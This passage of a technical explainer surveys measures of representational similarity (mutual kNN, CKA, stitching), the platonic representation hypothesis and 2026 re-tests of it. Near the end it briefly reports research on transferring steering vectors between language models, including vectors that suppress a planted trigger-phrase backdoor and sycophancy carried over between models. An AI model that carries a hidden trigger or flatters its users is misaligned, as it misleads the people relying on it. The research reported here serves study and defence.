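| Photo | Activation in A | Activations in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
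|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | (0, 0) | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| Dog | 1 | (0, 1) | cat, wolf | cat, car | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | 3 | (4, 2) | dog, cat | truck, car | 0 of 2 |
| Car | 7 | (3, 0) | truck, wolf | truck, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Truck | 8 | (4, 0) | car, wolf | car, wolf | 2 of 2 |

For the wolf, the distances in A are 2 to the dog, 3 to the cat, 4 to the car and 5 to the truck. In B they are 2 to the truck, 2.24 to the car, 4.12 to the dog and 4.47 to the cat. The wolf's two nearest neighbors are the dog and cat in A and the truck and car in B, so it contributes 0. The score is the average over all five items, (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6.

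That score is weak evidence of agreement, because two random lists of two, drawn from the other four photographs, would share one on average and score 0.5. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected score for unrelated representations is k/(n − 1), which is small when there are many inputs and few neighbours.

Mutual kNN ignores rotation, scale, the order of neighbours within each list, and any change in distance that leaves the lists the same. If the car and truck moved from 7 and 8 to 70 and 71 in network A, every list in the table would stay the same. Mutual kNN between the old and new versions of A would be 1, while linear CKA would be 0.92. Huh and colleagues wanted this tolerance and considered CKA too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter exactly how far apart two networks place unrelated things, such as an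 orange and Bill Gates.

### The hypothesis and its endpoint

The platonic representation hypothesis states that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events in the world that produced them correspond to the objects.

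The hypothesis holds that representations become more alike as models grow and improve, and that they converge toward a representation of the joint probability distribution over the events that generate the data, in other words of which things happen and which tend to happen together. Huh and colleagues expected models to approach this representation as they train on more data and more tasks. A weaker claim, which they call the "Anna Karenina scenario", is that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. That could be true even if the common representation reflected something other than reality, such as the habits of human photographers.

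They described one concrete candidate for the endpoint. Imagine a world made of separate events, in which each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. A network learns from pictures by telling apart pairs that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under some further conditions on the world, the best such network f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c,

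where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. The fraction shows how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Since every event has one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions. A network trained on captions would therefore arrive at the same table of inner products, apart from the constant.

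To see whether something similar happens with real data, Huh and colleagues looked at colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and placed colours that often occurred together close to one another. They made a second layout from language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both layouts roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people. This illustrates the idea, but colour is an unusually simple domain, and the evidence is a set of plots.

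In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) agree that independently trained systems share much of their relational structure, but consider it unjustified to infer that this structure reflects a fundamental level of reality. It could also come from the training algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions on Earth under which people produced all the data. Measuring agreement between models can't settle the dispute, because agreement would increase in each of these cases.

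The experiments that follow are the evidence Huh and colleagues presented in 2024. Later tests have revised it considerably. Gröger and colleagues found that convergence on whole-space measures such as CKA largely disappears after correcting for chance, though agreement about which inputs are neighbours remains. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend between language and vision models weakens when the comparison includes many more images.

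### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues first asked whether more capable vision models are more alike. They compared 78 models: 17 vision transformers, 60 ResNet convolutional networks trained on varied real and synthetic images, and one ResNet with random weights. To measure capability, they fitted linear readouts for the 19 classification tasks in VTAB, a benchmark for how well a model's representations transfer to new tasks. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78.

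Huh and colleagues then grouped the models by transfer performance and computed mutual kNN between the members of each group, using k = 10 and 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365. Models that solved more tasks were more aligned with one another, while the weaker models varied more.

The groups probably differed in more than capability. Many of the ResNets had been trained only on synthetic images, which probably made their representations of photographs unusual. The most capable models may also have included a large share of the transformers, which have similar designs. Some of the greater agreement among strong models could therefore come from similar architectures and training images. Mahner and colleagues' results support this explanation, since training images and tasks seemed to matter more than size or accuracy.

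Most of the alternative measures that Huh and colleagues tried ranked pairs of the 78 models in a similar order. However, they report that their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality.

### Language models and vision models

The more surprising experiment compared models trained on different kinds of data. A language model can't take a photograph as input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then treated each image and its caption as the same item. If a vision model placed photographs of a bridge and a harbour close together, for example, they could check whether a language model did the same with the captions.

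The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers trained in several ways, including classification, filling in hidden parts of images, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues calculated mutual kNN with k = 10 for every combination of layers and kept the highest score.

Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also tended to align more closely with the language models. The CLIP models had the highest alignment scores, which is unsurprising because they were trained on text as well as images, and their scores dropped when they were fine-tuned to classify images. The other vision models are more informative about convergence because they were trained without captions.

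The result depended on how the team measured alignment. They averaged the language model's activations over all the caption's tokens to get one vector per caption, and found no strong alignment when they used only the last token. They also tested a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are near neighbours in both models. With all 1,024 items as neighbours, this is the same as ordinary CKA, and the trend was inconclusive. The trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. The 2024 evidence across modalities was therefore mainly about which items are close to each other, and much less about the overall shape of the space.

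Huh and colleagues also tested whether language models that align more closely with vision models perform better. They added newer language models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and measured each one's alignment with DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without labels. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose linearly with alignment. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed low until alignment was fairly high and then rose steeply. They took this as support for the idea that models are converging on an accurate picture of the world. But larger language models are better at most things, so alignment and test scores could both rise with size without either contributing to the other.

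### A highest score of 0.16

In the main comparison between language and vision models, alignment reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. That is more than the 0.1 or so that unrelated representations would share (an alignment of 10/1,023, or roughly 0.01), although keeping the best of many layer combinations raises the chance level somewhat.

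Huh and colleagues asked whether a score of 0.16 shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain, and they left the question unanswered. A score of 1 is unrealistic because a short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. It is hard to say how far 0.16 falls short without an estimate of the highest score that such captions allow.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested one part of this explanation by using a language model to shorten very detailed image descriptions to various lengths and measuring alignment at each length. Longer captions gave higher scores, so at least some of the gap comes from missing information.

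Some information can't cross between modalities. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument requires each observation to contain everything about the event behind it, which real photographs and sentences do not. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which alignment is limited by how much information the two kinds of input share and by each model's capacity.

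"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mentions several further limits. Specialised systems might not converge. A model that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little use for each other's representations, and each may do better with shortcuts that ignore most of reality. Robotics had not yet shown the same level of convergence as vision and language. Researchers' habits could also make models similar for reasons unrelated to reality, since many developers want systems that reason like people and favour designs that run well on the available hardware. This is difficult to rule out with existing models because most come from a few design traditions.

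### Relations among inputs, not features or circuits

The hypothesis is about how networks arrange their inputs, not about whether they have the same neurons or SAE latents or compute anything in the same way. Researchers stitch networks together to investigate a separate question, whether one network could use another's representations.

If two networks reached the endpoint, where their tables of inner products are identical, they would also share features, because one representation would be a rotation of the other (after padding the narrower one with zeros). Real networks score far below this level, and as the enlarged fur neuron showed, a feature can be missing even when CKA is 0.9999.

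A score also covers only the inputs tested. Scenes from Places-365 and captions from Wikipedia contain few requests that a language model should refuse, so good agreement on them reveals little about refusal. Comparing a teacher and student on refusal would require harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. Even then, the score could be high because both models group requests by topic, such as chemistry or banking, whether or not the student separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

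## Re-tests of convergence with chance, dataset size and distance controlled

Larger models have wider layers and more of them, and either can raise the similarity score between two networks even when their representations are unrelated. This is a problem for the platonic representation hypothesis, because its main evidence is that scores rise with capability, and more capable models are usually larger. Scores also depend on how many items a test includes and on whether it compares exact distances or only which items are neighbours. In 2026, several groups repeated the comparisons with these factors controlled. Like the original experiments, these tests compare how networks arrange their inputs, not whether the networks share individual features.

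### Similarity between unrelated layers

Suppose two layers contain only random noise and have nothing to do with each other. Over endless inputs, no neuron in one would correlate with any neuron in the other. Over a limited number of inputs, small correlations appear by luck, and Gröger and colleagues calculated how they add up. Let the layers have d_x and d_y neurons, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and uncorrelated with the rest of its layer. Let C be the table of covariances between the two layers over n inputs. The expected square of each entry is 1/(n − 1), and there are d_x · d_y entries, so the expected sum of squares is

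E‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1).

With the 1,024 image-caption pairs that Huh and colleagues used, each entry contributes only about 0.001. But two layers with 768 and 4,096 neurons have more than 3 million entries, so the total is about 3,075.

This sum is the numerator of CKA. The denominator also grows with width, but not fast enough to cancel it. For Gaussian noise, CKA comes to roughly

√[ d_x d_y / ((n + d_x)(n + d_y)) ].

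Mutual kNN doesn't have this problem. If two representations are unrelated, each of the other n − 1 items is equally likely to appear on a list of k nearest neighbours. An item on one network's list therefore has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being on the other's, whatever the width, which gives the baseline mentioned earlier. With n = 1,024, the two baselines are:

| Neurons in each layer | CKA between unrelated layers | Mutual kNN, k = 10 |
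|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so they behave like narrower layers and have lower CKA baselines than these.

Width also exaggerates real similarity. Gröger and colleagues proved that if two layers share a signal whose true CKA is, for example, 0.25, the measured value climbs towards 1 as the layers widen and the number of inputs stays fixed. In a very wide noisy space, every item is almost perpendicular to every other. Both layers' tables of inner products therefore have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises the measured CKA.

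Depth adds a further bias when researchers keep only the best-matching pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers, while a 40-layer model and an 80-layer model have 3,200. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average in the smaller search and 3.6 in the larger. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller, but deeper models are still more likely to get a high score by chance.

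### Calibration against shuffled pairs

Instead of relying on a formula for each measure, Gröger and colleagues estimate the null baseline from the data:

1. They compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. They shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, and repeat the whole search over layers. They do this a few hundred times, each time applying one shuffle to all layers.
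3. They sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and take the value at the 95% point, τ. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. They report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling leaves each network unchanged, so width and depth affect the shuffled scores in the same way as the real one. Correcting for the threshold reduces a raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 to 0.20, and a raw mutual kNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 to 0.14.

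The group applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original experiment and using the same kind of Wikipedia data. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
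| Procrustes (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of pairs, all involving the vision model DINOv2. Calibration greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare the whole space, but left it intact for those that compare neighbours. Gröger and colleagues say the calibrated CKA scores show no systematic increase with size, although the correlation is still 0.45.

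All 204 pairs of vision and language models still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of alignment measure, so the models share some overall geometry on these data. But there is little evidence that they share more of it as language models improve.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how close neighbours are, using a version of CKA that counts only very close items as similar. At its narrowest setting, most calibrated scores were about zero, so the researchers concluded that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. This test is weak because the raw scores at that setting were close to 1. If the setting is so narrow that each item resembles only itself, every network produces the same table of similarities, and shuffling the items can't change it. A calibrated score of zero may mean only that the test could not detect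 agreement.

From these results they proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relations in the *Categories*. The hypothesis is weaker than the platonic one, because two spaces with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse is not true.

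### Neighbours in a larger collection

An item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues point out that ten items are about 1% of such a collection, so two models may choose the same neighbours for a photograph of a car only because both recognise cars. In a much larger collection, which contains many cars, the ten nearest depend on finer distinctions. A vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions that name the same make.

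To test this, they used DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B to find the nearest neighbours of the same 1,024 items in larger and larger collections. With k = 10, mutual kNN fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items, which means the average number of shared neighbours per item fell from 1.35 out of ten to 0.08. With k = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

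For k = 10, the chance level falls even faster than the score, from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in a million, so the final score is still far above chance. Koepke and colleagues accept this, but argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of about 1% shows only partial agreement. When they set k to 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours at 15 million items, the score stayed roughly constant as the collection grew.

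The drop persisted when the group reselected the best layers at each collection size, used larger models, and replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words written by a Gemini model, so it doesn't seem to come from poor captions or an unlucky choice of models. Among a million items, stronger language models no longer aligned better with DINOv2 at a finer level of detail (k = 10), but they did at a coarser one (k = 1% of the collection).

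Koepke and colleagues therefore reinterpret the Aristotelian result. The neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues called local covered about 1% of the data, so they may reflect only broad categories. On this reading, neighbour agreement and CKA both measure the same coarse overlap. This explains why neighbour agreement looks strong in a small collection, but not why calibration removes most of the capability trend from CKA and none of it from neighbour agreement.

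### Models that read the same kind of input

Koepke and colleagues tested whether mutual kNN falls in large collections simply because the task becomes harder, by comparing models of the same modality as the collection grew to a million items. OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of items at every size. Two versions of DINOv2 did so for 35% to 45%. The overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP, which are trained differently, was lower than between the two DINOv2 models but still much more stable than between a vision model and a language model. Scores within a modality at most halved, while the score between modalities fell about fiftyfold at k = 1.

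For distillation, this control matters more than the drop between images and text. A language-model student usually processes the same text as its teacher, so comparing them doesn't involve matching a photograph to an incomplete description. The closest analogue in these experiments is the OpenLLaMA pair, whose models differ in size but receive identical inputs. The result for that pair suggests that a student could share much of its teacher's fine-grained arrangement of inputs as well as its broad categories.

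The analogy is imperfect. The two OpenLLaMA models come from the same family and had similar training, and neither learned from the other. Some of their agreement probably comes from the text itself, because captions that share many words are easy to place close together.

In a further experiment, Koepke and colleagues gave vision models the photographs in ImageNet's validation set and gave language models generated descriptions of them. They measured agreement with CKA and with RSA, which here compares how two models rank all pairwise distances. They used the agreement between vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of that ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on RSA.

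The gap arises because CKA emphasises the largest principal components. When the group kept only the three largest for each model, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Adding the remaining components lowered it to 0.55, while CKA changed by only 0.01. In pairs of models from the same modality, RSA fell by at most 0.02. So models of the same modality share the structure in the smaller components, but vision and language models organise it differently. Longer descriptions helped only up to about 100–250 words.

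### Newer models and repeated captions

The original trend between capability and alignment came from models available by 2024. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to 19 of those language models, using benchmark scores to predict alignment with DINOv2, and then applied it to 36 newer models. With scores from four tests of knowledge and reasoning, including GSM8K, the line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average alignment. The stronger models' alignment seemed to level off. The line still had some predictive value with scores from HellaSwag and a test of predicting Wikipedia text, which are closer to what language models learn in pretraining.

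Instruction tuning does not explain this, because newer models without it also departed from the line. However, the group kept the vision side fixed. The levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but alignment might still rise again with better vision models.

They also tested what happens when an image has several valid captions, or a caption several valid images. Mutual kNN at k = 10 fell from 0.119 with one generated image per caption to 0.012 with twelve. It fell because an image's nearest neighbours were often other images made from the same caption. The text model had only one copy of each caption, so a caption's nearest neighbours were always different captions.

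This fall is weak evidence that the representations disagree, because CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 on the same data and RSA barely moved. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat it as a flaw in using mutual kNN on such data, where the metric can't distinguish real disagreement from an unequal number of images and captions. The drop in larger collections is better evidence of disagreement, because same-modality pairs largely avoided it.

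### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues contrasted mutual kNN, which is local and ignores exact distances, with CKA, which covers the whole space and depends on them. As You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out, this comparison changes two things at once. To separate them, they used four measures:

| | Compares which items are linked | Also compares the distances |
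|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual kNN | Mutual kNN weighted by distance agreement |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap weighted by distance agreement |

A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the smallest possible total length of links. It can be built by going through all pairs of items from closest to farthest and linking each pair unless a path of links already connects them. A tree on n items has n − 1 links, and the overlap score is the share of them that two networks' trees have in common.

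For the five photographs in the earlier mutual kNN example, network A, which arranges them by subject, has the links cat–dog, car–truck, dog–wolf and wolf–car. Network B, which is more sensitive to setting, has cat–dog, car–truck, wolf–truck and cat–car. Two of the four links match, so the overlap is 0.5. Two unrelated trees on n items would share 2/n of their links on average, which is 0.4 for five items and 0.002 for 1,024.

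To bring in distances, the researchers first divide each network's distances by a typical large distance in that network. They then give each shared link a weight between 0 and 1,

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are the link's rescaled lengths in the two networks. Here τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold used in calibration. If a link is 1% longer in one network than in the other, its weight is 0.99 when τ = 1, 0.37 when τ = 0.01, and practically zero when τ = 0.0001. A very large tolerance restores the original score.

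After calibration, agreement about which items are linked generally rose with capability for both neighbours and spanning trees. At tighter distance tolerances, scores fell and their relation with capability flattened for both. Whether a measure compared links or distances mattered more than whether it was local or global, which made a difference mainly at the strictest tolerances. The same pattern appeared for video and text, and when straight-line distances were replaced with an estimate that follows the local shape of the data. On this evidence, You and colleagues reject the claim that convergence is limited to local neighbourhoods.

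Their global measure is partly local, though. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the five-photograph example, three of each network's four links are nearest-neighbour links. The fourth, which joins the two main groups, differs between A and B. Two networks could therefore have a fairly high overlap because their nearest neighbours match, even if they connect the larger groups differently.

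Low scores at the strictest tolerance are unsurprising, because few pairs of separately trained networks could be expected to match distances to within a hundredth of a percent. The decline at moderate tolerances is more informative about real differences in geometry.

### Shared attributes as an explanation

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why networks agree on neighbours but not on distances. In this account, each input has a small set of attributes, such as "animal" or "indoors", and networks represent it as a weighted sum of directions for those attributes. The attributes are the same for every network, but the weights and directions vary, and training on limited data adds noise.

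If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the inner product of two inputs depends mainly on the attributes they share. Inputs that share many attributes will be close together in any such network, but how close depends on that network's weights. Two networks can therefore have similar neighbourhoods and different distances. Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this under assumptions that limit how much the weights can vary.

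They support the account with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When they replaced each model's activations with an SAE's sparse codes, the arrangement of inputs often became more similar across models. This supports feature sharing, because it suggests that part of the agreement comes from attributes that SAEs can isolate. But two sets of codes can arrange inputs alike even if their individual latents don't match one to one. Subtracting each model's average activation also improved alignment, as one would expect if some differences are offsets specific to each model.

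In another experiment, common English words aligned better than rare ones between language models and text-embedding models. The mismatch was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, just as sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of sample size. If the same holds for concepts, average alignment will overstate how well two networks agree on a concept that rarely appears in their training data.

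Bangachev and colleagues also dispute the explanation of why wider models have higher CKA. They think wider layers leave room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference and makes the representations more alike. In 30 models, SAE directions were closer to perpendicular in the wider ones. But calibration should preserve a real gain in similarity, because shuffling the pairs would destroy that gain and leave only the chance part in the baseline. Calibration removed most of the CKA trend, so this mechanism can probably explain only a small part of it.

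### Brain recordings and galaxies

Tests in other fields have given mixed support to the Aristotelian hypothesis. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models trained on EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. The recordings came from six people watching three hours of a television series, so the researchers could pair each stretch of EEG with the video and captions of the scene.

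Waehner and colleagues needed a different null baseline because brain activity and video both change gradually, so consecutive moments are neighbours in almost any representation. Shuffling the moments freely would destroy this continuity and set the baseline too low. Instead, they slid one recording along the other, wrapping the end around to the beginning, so that each kept its own continuity but the moments no longer corresponded. Raw mutual kNN between one family of EEG models and DINOv2 rose with the size of the EEG model, but so did the baseline, and the gap between them did not consistently grow.

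Waehner and colleagues measured each model's capability by how well a readout could predict standard EEG properties from it. Among EEG models, more capable ones agreed better with other families on both mutual kNN and CKA. Between EEG models and language models, CKA rose with capability, but mutual kNN showed no consistent relation. The Aristotelian hypothesis predicts the reverse. Waehner and colleagues suggest that basic sensory features may determine which EEG moments are neighbours, while the overall geometry reflects some shared meaning, but they did not test this. The result is tentative because it comes from six participants and one dataset.

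*The Platonic Universe*, by Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, found the opposite in astronomy. It applied eleven families of models to images and spectra of galaxies, and measured capability by how well simple readouts could recover physical properties such as a galaxy's mass and distance. Alignment rose with capability on mutual kNN but not on CKA. The increase on mutual kNN appeared even between images and spectra, which share almost no low-level patterns.

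### What remains in dispute

The groups that compared vision and language models agree that these models arrange matching items more similarly than expected by chance. They also agree that raw scores from models of different sizes are misleading without a baseline. None of the groups finds strong convergence in exact distances.

The studies disagree about the scale at which models' representations match. Gröger and colleagues call the match local, You and colleagues find it in both local and global links, and Koepke and colleagues call it coarse. Part of this disagreement is about wording, since the nearest 1% of a collection is local compared with the whole but coarse compared with the distinctions each model can make. Repeating the spanning-tree comparison on millions of items would help settle the rest, because each item would then have much closer neighbours.

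A more substantial dispute is whether agreement still grows with capability. Calibrated neighbour scores rise across the models in the original experiment, but the newer language models tested by Koepke and colleagues mostly do not continue that rise on reasoning benchmarks. The evidence for a plateau comes from pairing language models with vision models, so it doesn't show that agreement between two language models has stopped growing.

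## Whether similar representations carry out the same computation

A similarity score does not depend on the weights that come after the layers it compares, so two networks can score highly and still compute different things. Researchers test whether two networks carry out the same computation by feeding one network's activations into the other, or by working out the steps each network performs and comparing them.

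### How stitching works

Stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. Both parts stay frozen, and researchers train only a small layer between them. If h is the sender's activation vector at some layer, the stitched network computes

output = B_late(W h + b),

where B_late stands for the receiver's later layers and training adjusts only W and b. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's own error. If it is close to zero, the receiver works about as well with the sender's activations, after a linear map, as with its own. In the earlier example of curves and fur, a 45-degree rotation would be a perfect stitch between networks A and B.

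*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method and called the resulting networks "Franken-CNNs". The receiver was the image classifier AlexNet, which has an error of 43% on ImageNet. The senders had similar designs but were trained on different images.

| Sender's layers used | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places | Trained on both |
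|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| First three | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| First four | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| First five | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a trained stitch, the error was above 99%. With one, the first two layers were practically interchangeable, but the fifth layer of the network trained on scenes was much less so. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers describe the image generically and later ones are more specific to the task.

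In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) found much closer agreement between networks trained for the same task. They trained pairs of classifiers from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For several designs, including a vision transformer, stitching a pair at any layer lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The early layers of networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels could also replace those of a network trained with labels, lowering accuracy by up to 5 points.

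Stitching and CKA can give different results. In one comparison, CKA between matching layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues explain that a stitch can discard information the receiver doesn't use. Adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer would lower CKA, but a stitch could discard the noise. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. For example, early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000.

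A stitch that is too powerful could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked for this with an untrained sender and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives some mathematical support for linking stitching with the similarity of relations among inputs. It shows that the alignment of two networks' kernels can bound the error after stitching. The bound doesn't imply that a successful stitch means similar kernels.

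### Translation with few pairs or none

Ordinary stitching requires new training for every pair of networks. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) avoids this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. With anchors a₁ to a_m, the activation vector f(x) becomes a list of cosines:

r(x) = [cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(a_m))].

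Rotating or uniformly rescaling the space leaves these cosines unchanged. With the ball and the rug as anchors, the curled-up cat has the code (0.71, 0.71) in both network A and its rotated copy B. Later layers trained on one network's codes can therefore take the other's without a trained stitch. The method depends on the two spaces having nearly the same angles. For example, multiplying A's fur neuron by ten changes the cat's code to (0.10, 1.00).

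Both networks still have to process the same anchors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement for text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate between two models' embeddings using a separate collection of text for each model, with no passage in common. It maps embeddings from either model into a shared space, and from there into either model's space.

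Training combines several objectives. A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator is trained to produce embeddings that the second network misclassifies. The translator must also recover an embedding after mapping it into the shared space and back, and after mapping it into the other model's space and back. Finally, inner products between translated embeddings should match those typical of the target space. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of the main parts in a test on one pair of models, the translator failed completely.

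They tested each translation by finding its nearest neighbour among up to 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. They counted the match as correct if both embeddings came from the same text.

| Translation | Test texts | Average cosine with the true embedding | Correct nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.92 | 100% |
| GTR to E5 | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.83 | 84% |
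| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% |
| CLIP to Granite | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.74 | 72% |
| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.62 | 0% |

The first row is weak evidence, because Stella and GTE both derive from the language model BERT and their embeddings matched perfectly without translation. The second row is stronger evidence, because GTR derives from a different model and matching without translation did no better than chance. The cosines are a poor guide to quality, since for GTR and E5 a baseline method also reached 0.83 while matching almost none of the texts.

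The translator can use only the shapes of the two collections of embeddings, so its success is strong evidence that the text models represent relations among inputs in similar ways. But embedding models are a favourable case, because developers train them to place similar texts close together. The results on medical records show that even for these models, fine detail may not carry over to unfamiliar material.

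### Transferring steering vectors and features

Translating directions from one language model to another is more informative about computation when researchers test what the translated directions do. A steering vector is a direction that they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To transfer a steering vector v from model A to model B, they run the same texts through both models, fit a linear map W from A's activations to B's, and add W v to B's activations.

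In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a fitted map to transfer steering vectors from one language model to another. The transferred vectors changed the second model's behaviour in the intended way, and a map fitted for some concepts also worked for others. Vectors from smaller models could steer larger ones. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors that made models refuse harmful requests and vectors that suppressed a planted behaviour set off by a trigger phrase.

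*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to SAEs. They mapped a small model's SAE into a larger model's residual stream and started training from it, which could halve the compute needed for the larger SAE. Transferred readouts and steering vectors also kept much of their effect. Features related to meaning transferred differently from those related to text structure, so a good average doesn't guarantee that a particular feature will transfer. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder results were also mixed, since sycophancy carried over from Llama to Qwen but some political behaviours did not.

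A successful transfer shows that model B responds to the translated direction much as model A responds to the original, but not that B uses this direction without steering. B's refusals might normally rely on a different mechanism, even if B also refuses when researchers push its activations far enough along the translated direction. Anyone who wants to use the direction as a monitor also needs to check that harmful requests activate it in B without steering, and that removing it stops the refusals.

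### Stitching unrelated representations

A low stitching penalty is weaker evidence than it first appears. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of a small image classifier could feed with high accuracy into much earlier layers of another, which normally receive a far less processed image. They suspected that the stitch had produced activations different from those the receiving network normally receives, but which lead to similar outputs.

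Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks whose information they could control. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits from shape alone and another to recognise plain patches of colour, with each colour standing for one class. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using only the patches to train and test the stitch. Although the patches contained no digits, the stitched network classified 100% of them correctly at every layer, compared with the digit network's usual 99%.

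They also replaced the sender with random numbers, drawing a random vector for each of ten classes and making 6,000 noisy copies of each. The digit network classified these well after stitching. In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that the sender's 7 had to become the receiver's 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers, although a network that distinguishes 7 from 8 must represent them differently.

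The likely explanation is that the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each class. If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points, so it can be trained to make the receiver give the required labels, regardless of what the clusters originally meant. Smith and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they added enough noise to blur the clusters together. Bansal and colleagues' test with an untrained sender doesn't rule out this explanation, because an untrained network has no such clusters.

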